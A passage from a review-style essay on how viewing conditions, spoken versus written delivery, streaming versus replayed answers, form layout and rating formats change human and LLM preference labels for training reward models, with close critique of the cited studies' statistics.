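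These gains don't show how much it helps to know the screen, because the test compares each original predictor with a version that had additional training on this kind of video and voter. That training might help even without the viewing conditions. Also, both videos in a comparison appear on the same phone, and the small network receives only one predictor score for each. If the network's output always rose with that score, it could never change which video ranked first. The gains must therefore come from cases where the network reverses the predictor's order, or from the treatment of ties, and neither is an obvious way to correct for a screen.

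The researchers also estimated how much each viewing condition contributed to the adapted scores. In the fitted model, brightness and physical screen size contributed most, while pixel density and room light had weaker but systematic effects. However, the app recorded brightness as a share of each phone's maximum, so half brightness could mean very different amounts of light on a cheap phone and an expensive one.

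### Why some studies find little effect

A large study of photographs seems to contradict all this. In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) described the LIVE In the Wild collection, which has over 350,000 ratings of 1,162 photographs from more than 8,100 online raters. They asked the raters what kind of device they were using and roughly how far away it was. On five randomly chosen photographs, scores hardly differed between types of device, and the difference between viewing distances was not statistically significant.

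The photographs themselves probably explain much of this. According to Huang and colleagues, most were only 500 by 500 pixels. The two raters in the earlier example would see such a photograph at almost the same size, since it covers about 13 degrees of the visual field on the monitor and 11 if it fills the width of the phone. The faults were also different, since the photographs had camera shake, heavy grain and bad exposure, which are often obvious on any screen. Safonov and Vatolin left amateur footage with faults like these out of their study because, they say, its perceived quality stays fairly consistent across displays.

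The analysis could also have missed a moderate effect. Ratings of the same photograph had an average standard deviation of 19 points on the 100-point scale. If 30 people had used each of two devices, a difference between their averages would have been statistically significant only if it was at least about 10 points, or 0.4 on a five-point scale. Broad categories such as "laptop" also make differences harder to detect because they combine good screens with poor ones. Ghadiyaram and Bovik caution that more detail about screens might reveal an effect. *Quality Assessment of Low Light Restored Images* (2022) also found no significant influence of screen size, resolution or distance, but it too tested only five images and gives a similar warning.

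The eye adjusts to the colour of light, so white paper looks white in both daylight and yellow lamplight. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, argue that people adjust to a screen's colour cast in the same way. They had 325 people use their own devices to match words such as "banana" to one of 480 colours. To check whether differences between screens mattered, they measured 16 of the colours on three uncalibrated monitors and compared the shifts with simulated changes in lighting. The screen shifts did not differ significantly from the lighting shifts, either before or after they applied a standard formula for visual adaptation to both.

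The argument is plausible for broad categories such as red and green, but the test is weak evidence for it. It used too few colours and monitors to rule out a difference. The researchers also matched the simulated lighting to the monitors' greys and average colours, which made similar results more likely. They calculated the adaptation from a formula and did not compare people's choices on different screens. Even perfect adaptation to a colour cast would not restore detail that a screen is too small or too dark to show.

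The screen can strongly affect how people judge faint compression faults but have very little effect on how they judge a badly exposed snapshot or the colour of a banana. Finding no effect with one kind of material is therefore weak evidence that there is none with another.

### Taste in generated images

Almost all the evidence above concerns visible faults. Raters of AI-generated images often answer a broader question, such as which picture they prefer, and the screen could affect those answers differently. No published study appears to have tested this directly by showing people the same pairs of generated images on phones and on monitors and comparing their choices.

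In many existing datasets, everyone used the same type of screen, so the ratings can't show what a different screen would do. For *AIGCIQA2023* (2023), 28 students rated generated images on an iMac from about 60 centimetres away. *A Perceptual Quality Assessment Exploration for AIGC Images* (2023) used an iMac at 45 centimetres, and *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (2023) used a 27-inch monitor at about 70 centimetres. Using the same setup for everyone makes ratings within each dataset easier to compare, though.

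Larger datasets probably include judgments made on many kinds of screen, without identifying the screens. *HPSv3* (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons to train a model of image preferences. Its raters first had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the dataset. The description of this procedure doesn't mention screens. Other labels came from Midjourney users on the chat platform Discord, which runs on both phones and computers.

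Two experiments come a little closer to taste. Before their main study, Hammou and colleagues tried letting people compare a video on a bright display with one on a dim display. They abandoned the idea because choices were strongly biased towards the brighter display, even though brightness makes compression faults easier to see. An effect on the visibility of faults can thus run in the opposite direction to an effect on what people choose. *Reducing Lateral Visual Biases in Displays* (2019) tested a method that adjusts images to counteract optical illusions, and found that moderate changes in display brightness had no consistent effect on viewers' choices. In that test, both images in a comparison were on the same display, as they usually are when people compare generated images. A brighter screen would brighten both images and might not favour either. (Whether reward models favour brighter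 or more colourful images is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Screen size seems more likely to matter. The two million votes that Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected through mobile apps covered coherence and fit to the prompt as well as preference. Phone users could easily miss a malformed finger or garbled lettering in the background, but they would still see the colours, the composition and the main subject. If so, a reward model trained on phone votes would penalise small errors less than one trained on votes from large monitors. The video and photograph studies make this a reasonable prediction, but nobody has measured the size of the effect for generated images.

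## Does the way an answer is delivered change the verdict?

A rater may read a chatbot's answer or hear it, and text can appear all at once or a few words at a time. A reward model that receives only the words cannot distinguish these cases. Both differences seem to affect which answer people prefer, though the evidence is stronger for the speed at which text appears.

### Reading and listening

For *Same Words, Different Judgments*, researchers at the University of California San Diego took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. Each prompt came with two answers, which the researchers also converted to speech in one neutral synthetic voice. They randomly assigned raters to read or listen to the answers. Both groups read the earlier conversation and then received the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each clip to the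 end once and could then replay it.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. Most judged answers to 20 prompts, so each answer received about nine scores from readers and nine from listeners.

The two groups gave the higher average score to the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts. Agreement on about 50 would be expected by chance.

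| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two scores when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Rise in score for the same increase in length | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Advantage of the answer presented second | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Reliability of one rater's scores | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the group's average scores | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but the effect was weaker for listeners, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Unlike readers, listeners can't skip the dull parts or see at a glance that an answer is long. The advantage of coming second did not differ significantly between the groups. This advantage is small compared with the gaps between answers at which people chose a winner, so it matters mainly when two answers are close.

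Average scores did not drift over the 20 trials, even though people worked faster as they went on. Among listeners, whose sessions averaged 47 minutes, the margin of error allows a change of at most about 3.5 points in either direction from the first trial to the last. This test would not detect raters who became less careful but kept the same average.

The largest reversals suggest how listening could change a choice. One user asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers scored an answer with three facts 82 and an answer with one fact 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. In another pair, one answer ended with a stray piece of invented dialogue. Readers barely minded, and one called it "extra junk", but listeners scored that answer 34 and the other 75. Both prompts were among the three most extreme of 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the reversals.

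### How much of the disagreement is chance?

Two groups of readers would not always pick the same winner either, because nine people are a small sample. The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. If one rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

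$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

By a common convention, a reliability of 0.5 counts as moderate and 0.75 as good. The researchers conclude that moderate reliability takes three or four raters and good reliability about nine. For good reliability, the formula gives seven raters for speech and ten for text.

These figures are for the scores of single answers, but the winner depends on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which can be much noisier. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group into random halves and checked whether both halves picked the same winner. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts for readers and 56% for listeners. With so few prompts, the true figures could be anywhere from about 43% to 70%.

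The results look similar across all the prompts. One rater's scores gave the same winner as the whole group's on about 60% of prompts. But the group included that rater, and if nine people scored at random, any one of them would agree with the group's average about as often.

A rough calculation shows what this means for the 53%. If the score differences from two groups have correlation $\rho$ and follow a bell curve, the groups pick the same winner with probability

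$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

If listening changed nothing, the expected agreement between readers and listeners would depend on how reliable the score differences are. If they were as reliable as the scores themselves, the correlation would be $\sqrt{0.81\times0.74}\approx0.77$, and the two groups would agree on 78% of prompts. If they were only as reliable as the split halves suggest, the full groups would agree on about 59%. The observed agreement of 53% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is clearly below 78% but compatible with 59%.

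Listening probably does change some choices, but the study can't show that it changes nearly half of them. A statistical model fit the scores significantly better when it let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt. In that model, listening typically moved the difference between two answers by about 13 points, in either direction. The winner also changed for 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and for 35% of the rest. Chance alone can push disagreement up to 50% but not reliably beyond it, so the 68% suggests some true reversals. However, the researchers could have divided the prompts in many other ways, which weakens this evidence.

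### Other voices and a spoken conversation

The researchers then had 48 new raters listen to 30 of the prompts in one of three other voices. Two of the voices gave results close to the original's. When a rater chose a winner, the average gaps between the answers' scores were 26 and 28 points for these voices. The third voice varied in pitch almost twice as much as the original, and its gap was 37 points, closer to the 41-point gap among readers on the same prompts. A flat voice may make answers sound more alike than they are, but the difference between the third voice and the original was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

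The choice of voice also changed how much listeners preferred longer answers. With the expressive voice, they favored longer answers at least as much as readers did. That voice was also the fastest, at 200 words a minute against 158 for the original voice, so long answers took less time to hear. It therefore doesn't seem that listeners always have a weaker preference for length than readers do.

In a second variation, 45 people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers, and the effect of length nearly vanished. When one voice read both sides of the conversation, 10 of the 22 raters gave almost every answer a similar score, so that group's results are hard to interpret. When the user and the chatbot had different voices, only 2 of 23 raters did this, and the gap between scores was close to the gap for readers.

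Listeners also rated the sound quality of each clip on a separate slider. When that rating was one standard deviation higher, the content score was about eight points higher. Sound quality may have influenced how listeners judged the words, as loudness can, but listeners who liked an answer may also have rated its sound more generously. Adjusting for sound quality did not remove the effects of length and order.

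### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Most chatbots *stream* their answers, showing the text on the screen while the model is still writing it. An operator can also store an answer and show it again when someone else asks the same question. A French public website did both, choosing between them at random.

The government site compar:IA lets visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that its leaderboard ranks models with Bradley–Terry scores. They list response time as a possible source of bias, and suggest that people may see faster answers as "more fluent or reliable" and mark down slower ones whatever their content. The site holds back the first answer until the second model has also started writing,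 but one answer can still finish long before the other.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Worth the Wait?* using the site's published data. From March 2026, the site stored recent first answers to save money. If a visitor's prompt matched one that the same model had answered in roughly the past two days, the site randomly chose whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The programmers had meant to release the stored text in small pieces so it would look streamed, but the server cut the pauses short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer took 4.3 seconds.

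Because the draw was random, the effect of delivery can be separated from that of content. Replayed and new answers came from the same models, responded to the same prompts, and differed in average length by about 1%. The draw had no detectable relation to the time of day or the visitor's experience with the site.

Replayed answers won 22% of the 474 votes in which they faced a new answer and the visitor picked a winner. After adjusting for the prompt and the pair of models, the researchers estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 34).

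They also tracked 265 texts that had received such votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of the time when it was new and streaming, and 29% when the site replayed it. This comparison is not fully random, but differences in wording cannot explain the drop. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the drop is about 1.2 points, more than twice the estimated effect of making a speech clip 6 decibels louder.

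Visitors could attach reasons to their votes. Compared with the same text when streamed, a replay was 23 points less likely to be called "complete", 12 points more likely to be called "superficial" and 7 points more likely to be called "incorrect". Raters' reasons can therefore look like judgments of content when delivery has influenced the vote.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people may value an answer more when they can watch the work behind it, or that text may be easier to follow as it unfolds, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Contrast between the two halves of the screen explains part of the penalty for replays, but probably not all of it. When both answers in a conversation were new, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a new answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay.

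The size of the effect may not carry over to other prompts. A replay required two people to type the same thing, so many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of a country is, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers analyzed. The penalty was larger for long answers than for short ones, but the estimates for short and medium answers are imprecise. Few visitors voted, so across all conversations with an answer that could have come from storage, a replay lowered the share of them that the answer won by only 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%.

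### Slow answers and follow-up questions

A replay is an extreme case because it removes streaming altogether. To study ordinary differences in speed, Chen and colleagues analyzed 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. Slow answers are often long or come from models that reason before replying, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of speed and content. The researchers therefore measured how much longer each answer took than usual for its model and length. They then used busy days, when a provider's computers slowed down for everyone, to isolate delays unrelated to the question.

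These delays had no detectable effect on votes. For an answer that took twice as long as usual, the estimated change in its chance of winning ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But longer delays did make people less likely to keep talking to the chatbots. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around one to two minutes.

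Votes may not reflect this kind of drawback because they compare two answers. If both are slow, the visitor loses time but still has to choose one of them, whereas someone using a single chatbot can leave.

The researchers found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Across 4.4 million replies, users were less likely to send another message after a slow reply. Based on busy periods, they estimated that doubling the wait reduced the chance of another message by about 1.2 percentage points from a base of 39%. The estimate varied across groups, and for newer models and for first replies it was not clearly different from zero. Stopping is also an ambiguous signal, because some people stop when they have what they need.

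### Speed in controlled experiments

In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice tasks. They set the first word of each answer to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at a fixed pace. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although some found the long waits frustrating. The delay made no clear difference to how they used the chatbot. Because the model wrote its answers live, the texts differed between groups, but random assignment should have balanced this out.

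This result doesn't contradict the votes on compar:IA. That site shows neither answer until both models have started, so a slow start by one model delays both answers and can't give either an advantage in the vote. The participants in the experiment also rated one chatbot at a time instead of comparing two answers side by side.

In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) varied how fast the text appeared. They prepared 54 questions with four answers each, either accurate or flawed and either concise or padded. A program displayed the answers at 100, 20 or 10 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word) and inserted a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds. More than 70 people gave 15,174 usable sets of ratings for overall impression, content and responsiveness on five-point scales.

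People rated answers highly at the fastest display speed and much lower at the slowest, 10 tokens per second, even though that is still faster than most people read English. They mostly tolerated a 3-second pause, but gave lower ratings when the pause lasted 5 or 7 seconds. Pauses in the middle of an answer lowered ratings slightly less than pauses near the beginning or end.

People may like fast streaming and still distrust an answer that appears instantly, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the penalty for replayed answers. Every answer in the experiment included a pause of at least 3 seconds, and even the fastest appeared token by token. The participants also knew that they were rating responsiveness.

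Overall ratings correlated at 0.93 with content ratings and 0.47 with responsiveness ratings. Guo and colleagues conclude that content matters most and speed comes second. That ranking depends partly on the answers they chose, because half of the answers contained deliberate errors. Two good chatbots differ much less in content than a correct answer and a wrong one do, so delivery could account for a larger share of the result when people compare them.

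### When speed belongs in the judgment

According to Chen and colleagues, whether delivery is a problem depends on what the votes are meant to measure. Delivery should count in a ranking of services but not in a ranking of the text that models write.

The replay penalty is an artifact for almost any purpose. Appearing all at once doesn't make an answer less correct, and the website, not the model, decides how to display it. When random draws affect all models equally, the penalty mostly adds noise to the labels. It becomes a bias if the site replays one model's answers more often than another's. For example, replaying a model's answers in an extra 10% of its comparisons would lower its win rate by about 2.6 points. Models that the site shows often would be more exposed to this bias, because they are more likely to have a stored answer.

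Waiting time is a harder case. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should care about it, because a slow model that writes slightly better answers may be the worse choice. For a reward model that scores text, however, waiting time is hidden context. It can't learn that people dislike waiting, but it could learn to favour or penalise features of the text that tend to accompany a delay, such as the style of models that reason for a long time. The compar:IA results suggest that this risk is small when two answers stream side by side, because ordinary delays barely affected the votes.

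Music Arena and compar:IA hold back the faster system's output, which keeps differences in speed from influencing votes on content. A high place on either site's leaderboard is therefore no evidence that users would find a system's response time acceptable. An operator can measure response time directly and report it next to the votes.

The published compar:IA data flag which answers were replays, so anyone training a reward model on the votes can leave the replays out. They also include the total time each answer took on the site's server, but not when its words appeared on the visitor's screen.

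## Do the layout and wording of the form change the labels?

The form that raters fill in can change their labels even when the items and definitions stay the same. In an experiment with 917 people, layout alone changed the share of tweets that raters called hateful or offensive by about seven percentage points. The models trained on those labels agreed with each other more than the labels did, but one layout still clearly affected the models. The effect of having people rate answers one at a time or choose between two is harder to judge, because raters disagree so much in either format.

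### What survey research predicts

Small changes to a survey question can change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television instead of whether it should "allow" them. Such changes affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, and whether one chatbot answer is better than another is often a matter of opinion.

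People also *satisfice*, meaning they settle for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. A rater given a list of boxes may tick the first one that fits and ignore the rest. Some people will give a false answer if it shortens the survey.

Others have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that such people often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also note that results change dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. In PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations from the previous section, one rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Rating forms can easily require an answer from people who have no preference. For example, Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that asked the user to choose between two answers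 with almost the same content.

The wording of an item may affect its ratings, as may the wording of the question. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so some of these differences might have appeared without any rewording.

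Raters can also read the same question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each rater again would not reveal this, because each could give the same answer both times.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues tested whether layout affects training data. They chose 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection, including some that earlier raters had agreed about and some that they had disagreed about. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

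Everyone read the same tutorial and could reopen its definitions of hate speech and offensive language at any time. They could label a tweet as either, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout, which gave 44,900 usable sets of labels.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: one screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
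| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters may have satisficed by ticking only one box when two applied, which would lower both rates. Or seeing the two categories together may have made them think too hard about the difference. The hate speech button always came first, and the researchers regret not including a version with the buttons reversed.

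Raters labelled more tweets as hate speech when that question came first, though the difference between layouts B and C is only 1.4 points. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but it is about two standard errors even if all labels are treated as independent, which labels from the same person are not. Kern and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues that found a larger difference in the same direction: 46.6% with hate speech first and 39.3% with it second. In layouts D and E, each label was also rarer when it came in the second pass through the tweets, possibly because of fatigue, which the next section covers.

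Developers can expect splitting the task across two screens to change the labels, but the direction is less predictable. In Beck's experiment, raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 35.4% or 33.8% when the questions were split across two screens. Kern and colleagues instead found fewer offensive labels with the single screen.

Raters labeled each tweet yes or no. If a layout made them more inclined to say yes to every tweet by the same amount, the ranking of the tweets would stay the same, but the experiment does not test this.

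### What the classifiers learned

To see whether the differences carried over to models, Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt to sort text into categories. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750, using labels from all five layouts. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

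The classifiers' scores are given as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing scores 50%. On the combined test labels, classifiers for offensive language scored 77.2% when trained on labels from the single screen and between 79.2% and 80.2% when trained on labels from the other layouts. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

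The layout used to collect training labels seemed to affect the classifiers for offensive language, since the one trained on single-screen labels did worst on every set of test labels. Classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, but every classifier for offensive language tended to score lower when the test labels came from the single screen. Someone who tested two models on labels from different forms could therefore mistake a difference between the forms for a difference between the models.

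Agreement between the layouts is more informative. The researchers took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and calculated *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They did the same for the classifiers' predictions.

| Average agreement between layouts | Raters' labels | Classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all pairs of layouts | 0.53 | 0.79 |
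| Offensive language, pairs among B to E | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Offensive language, A with each of the others | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The classifiers mostly agreed with each other more than the raters did. Much of the disagreement in the labels is probably noise, because each majority label comes from only three people. A model that learns from thousands of labels averages out much of this noise.

For offensive language, however, the single-screen layout differed more from the others in the classifiers' predictions than in the raters' labels. The other layouts agreed with one another more than with the single screen, by about 0.08 for the labels and 0.16 for the predictions. This is what one would expect if training removed random disagreement and kept a systematic difference between the forms. But without two classifiers trained on labels from separate groups of raters who used the same form, it isn't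 possible to tell exactly how much of the remaining disagreement comes from layout.

Language models' labels also change with the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task. When a model repeated the same version, the median agreement between its labels was 0.91 on a scale like Krippendorff's. Between versions, the median fell to 0.76. Presenting six tweets at once instead of one lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

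Putting both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 1.1 or 2.7 points, depending on which question came first. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge therefore can't assume that a form tested on people will affect the judge in the same way. Running the judge repeatedly on one version of the task would not reveal the difference.

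### Changing the question and training the rater

Developers can also use the form deliberately, to get labels that better fit the formula they train with. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters compare some quantity but leaves open which one. When people compare short clips of someone playing a game, they could judge by the points scored in the clip or by how good the player's decisions were.

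Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people towards one or the other. They taught participants the rules of a simple delivery game and then showed them pairs of short routes with the same starting point. The quality of the decisions on a route is measured by its *regret*, the number of points that they cost the player:

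$$\text{regret}=V_{\text{start}}-(R+V_{\text{end}})$$

Here $R$ is the number of points scored on the route, and $V$ is the most points that can still be scored from a given position. Suppose that each move loses 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the destination is worth 50. A van starts five moves from the destination, so $V_{\text{start}}=45$. If it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up a coin, it has $-2$ points and can still earn 42, so its regret is $45-(-2+42)=5$. If it drives three squares towards the destination, it has $-3$ points and can still earn 48, so its regret is $45-(-3+48)=0$. The van makes better decisions on the second route, even though it scores fewer points there.

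In three separate interventions, the researchers displayed the points or the regret next to each route, trained people to work out one of these quantities and choose by it, or changed only the question. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| Intervention | Rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | least regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
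| Training | points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | least regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | least regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | least regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity worked well, even though nobody told participants to use it. Each group in this test had about 40 people, compared with nine or ten in the others. But a developer can't normally display the quantity, because the scoring rule is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

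Training is more practical, and it worked for both rules in the original game. The trained participants also got a more pointed question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the gain isn't due to the lessons alone. In a new game, training in the regret rule made no difference. People trained in that rule found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the points rule, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. The untrained group already followed the regret rule 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

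Labels that conform better to a rule also aren't necessarily closer to what people want. In the original game, participants trained in the points rule learned to apply it but rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while the regret group rated theirs at 6.3.

Changing the question had the weakest effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the points rule by about ten percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.016 treats 871 choices as independent although only 18 people made them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not increase agreement with the regret rule. In a version of the game with an element of chance, agreement fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

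The team also used each set of choices to learn a scoring rule for the game, then checked whether a computer player following that rule would do nearly as well as possible. In the game without chance, the player reached that level more often with rules learned from either reworded question than with rules learned from the neutral one. Some of the improvement may be luck, since one of the reworded questions had barely affected people's choices. Training people in the points rule made their choices fit that rule better but led to poor results, at least partly because the data lacked certain kinds of route pairs.

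Most chatbot training compares single answers instead of sequences of decisions, and for single answers the two rules are largely the same. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how rewording would affect ordinary preference labels. The experiment does show that "which do you prefer?" and "which is better?" can be different questions. If a developer pools the answers to both, which question was asked becomes hidden context, as with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in the first section.

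### Giving raters more information

A form also determines what raters know when they decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how this affects a reward model. They started with a model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks that test whether the better answer gets the higher score. They then added data that people had checked under one of three procedures.

| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
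|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidance for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which described the type of task, how subjective and controversial it was, and what a good answer would need. Under the full procedure, raters had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, but they could not leave the decision to the assistant.

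The same people worked under all three procedures, but on different sets of examples so that they could not remember their earlier decisions. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.4-point gain and the 0.7-point step from the first procedure to the second are therefore too small to distinguish from a difference between the examples. The gain from the full procedure is well outside that range.

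Several of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues use reward factual accuracy, correct mathematics or working code, where a rater with a search engine has an obvious advantage. Better tools might help less with judgments of tone or style. AI assistance could also pull people's labels towards the assistant's preferences, which the test does not measure. Still, the result suggests that some apparent limits of human judgment come from the form, because two answers may seem equally good to a rater who has no way to check them.

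### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B in a direct comparison yet give B the higher rating. The most detailed test of this with chatbot answers is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which used 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Thirteen online workers rated the answers individually from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and turned the ratings into choices by checking which answer scored higher.

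The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. That sounds alarming, but most of the disagreements involve ties.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. The average gap in ratings was largest when both favoured the same answer, so converting only clear differences into preference labels should avoid some of the conflict. The TuneJury team did this by requiring a gap of at least half a point.

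Different people used each format, so ordinary disagreement between raters is part of the 59%. Within the comparison format, the researchers checked one rater's choice against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives $40.6+45.0/2=63.1\%$, so the formats agreed about as well as raters who all used the comparison format.

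Format may still have some effect, since two groups of three should agree more than one person and a group, but the effect is probably much smaller than the headline figure suggests. The researchers also collected ratings of both answers side by side, and these conflicted with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs. They conclude that people focus on different qualities when they see two answers together, but noise would produce a similar rate of conflict.

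It is also unclear which qualities those would be. The paper's abstract reports that raters gave denser answers higher ratings but judged by accuracy when comparing answers. But in one of the paper's detailed examples, people preferred the denser answer in a comparison and marked it down when rating it alone.

The same problem occurs in a single AI model, where differences between raters can't explain it. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons conflicted for 58% of about 42,000 pairs, although again mostly because of ties. The two formats favoured opposite answers in 8.9% of all pairs, or 38% of those where both produced a winner.

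Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers a language model gave to a prompt, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the language model won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the ratings-trained one and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the answers separately, the ratings-trained reward model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one raised it by 4.3.

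The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in the same format. The advantage for the comparison-trained model is plausible, though with 553 prompts it is only about two standard errors. The 0.7-point difference in the other direction is far too small to support their conclusion. A developer who tests a system using only the format it was trained with may overestimate the improvement.

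Scores based on many judgments can agree across formats much better than choices on individual pairs do. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to human comparisons. Such a set can include texts that are far apart on the scale, which are easy to order in either format.

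Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges do better when they compare answers or score them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers irrelevant features that a judge was known to favour. This flipped about 35% of the judge's comparisons but only 9% of its separate scores. The speech judges in the section on sound showed a similar pattern, favouring louder clips mainly in direct comparisons. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats in how well models matched reference labels. Comparisons may be as accurate as ratings on ordinary answers but easier to exploit, which matters more when a system is being trained to win them.

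## Do order, surrounding items and time on task change the choice?

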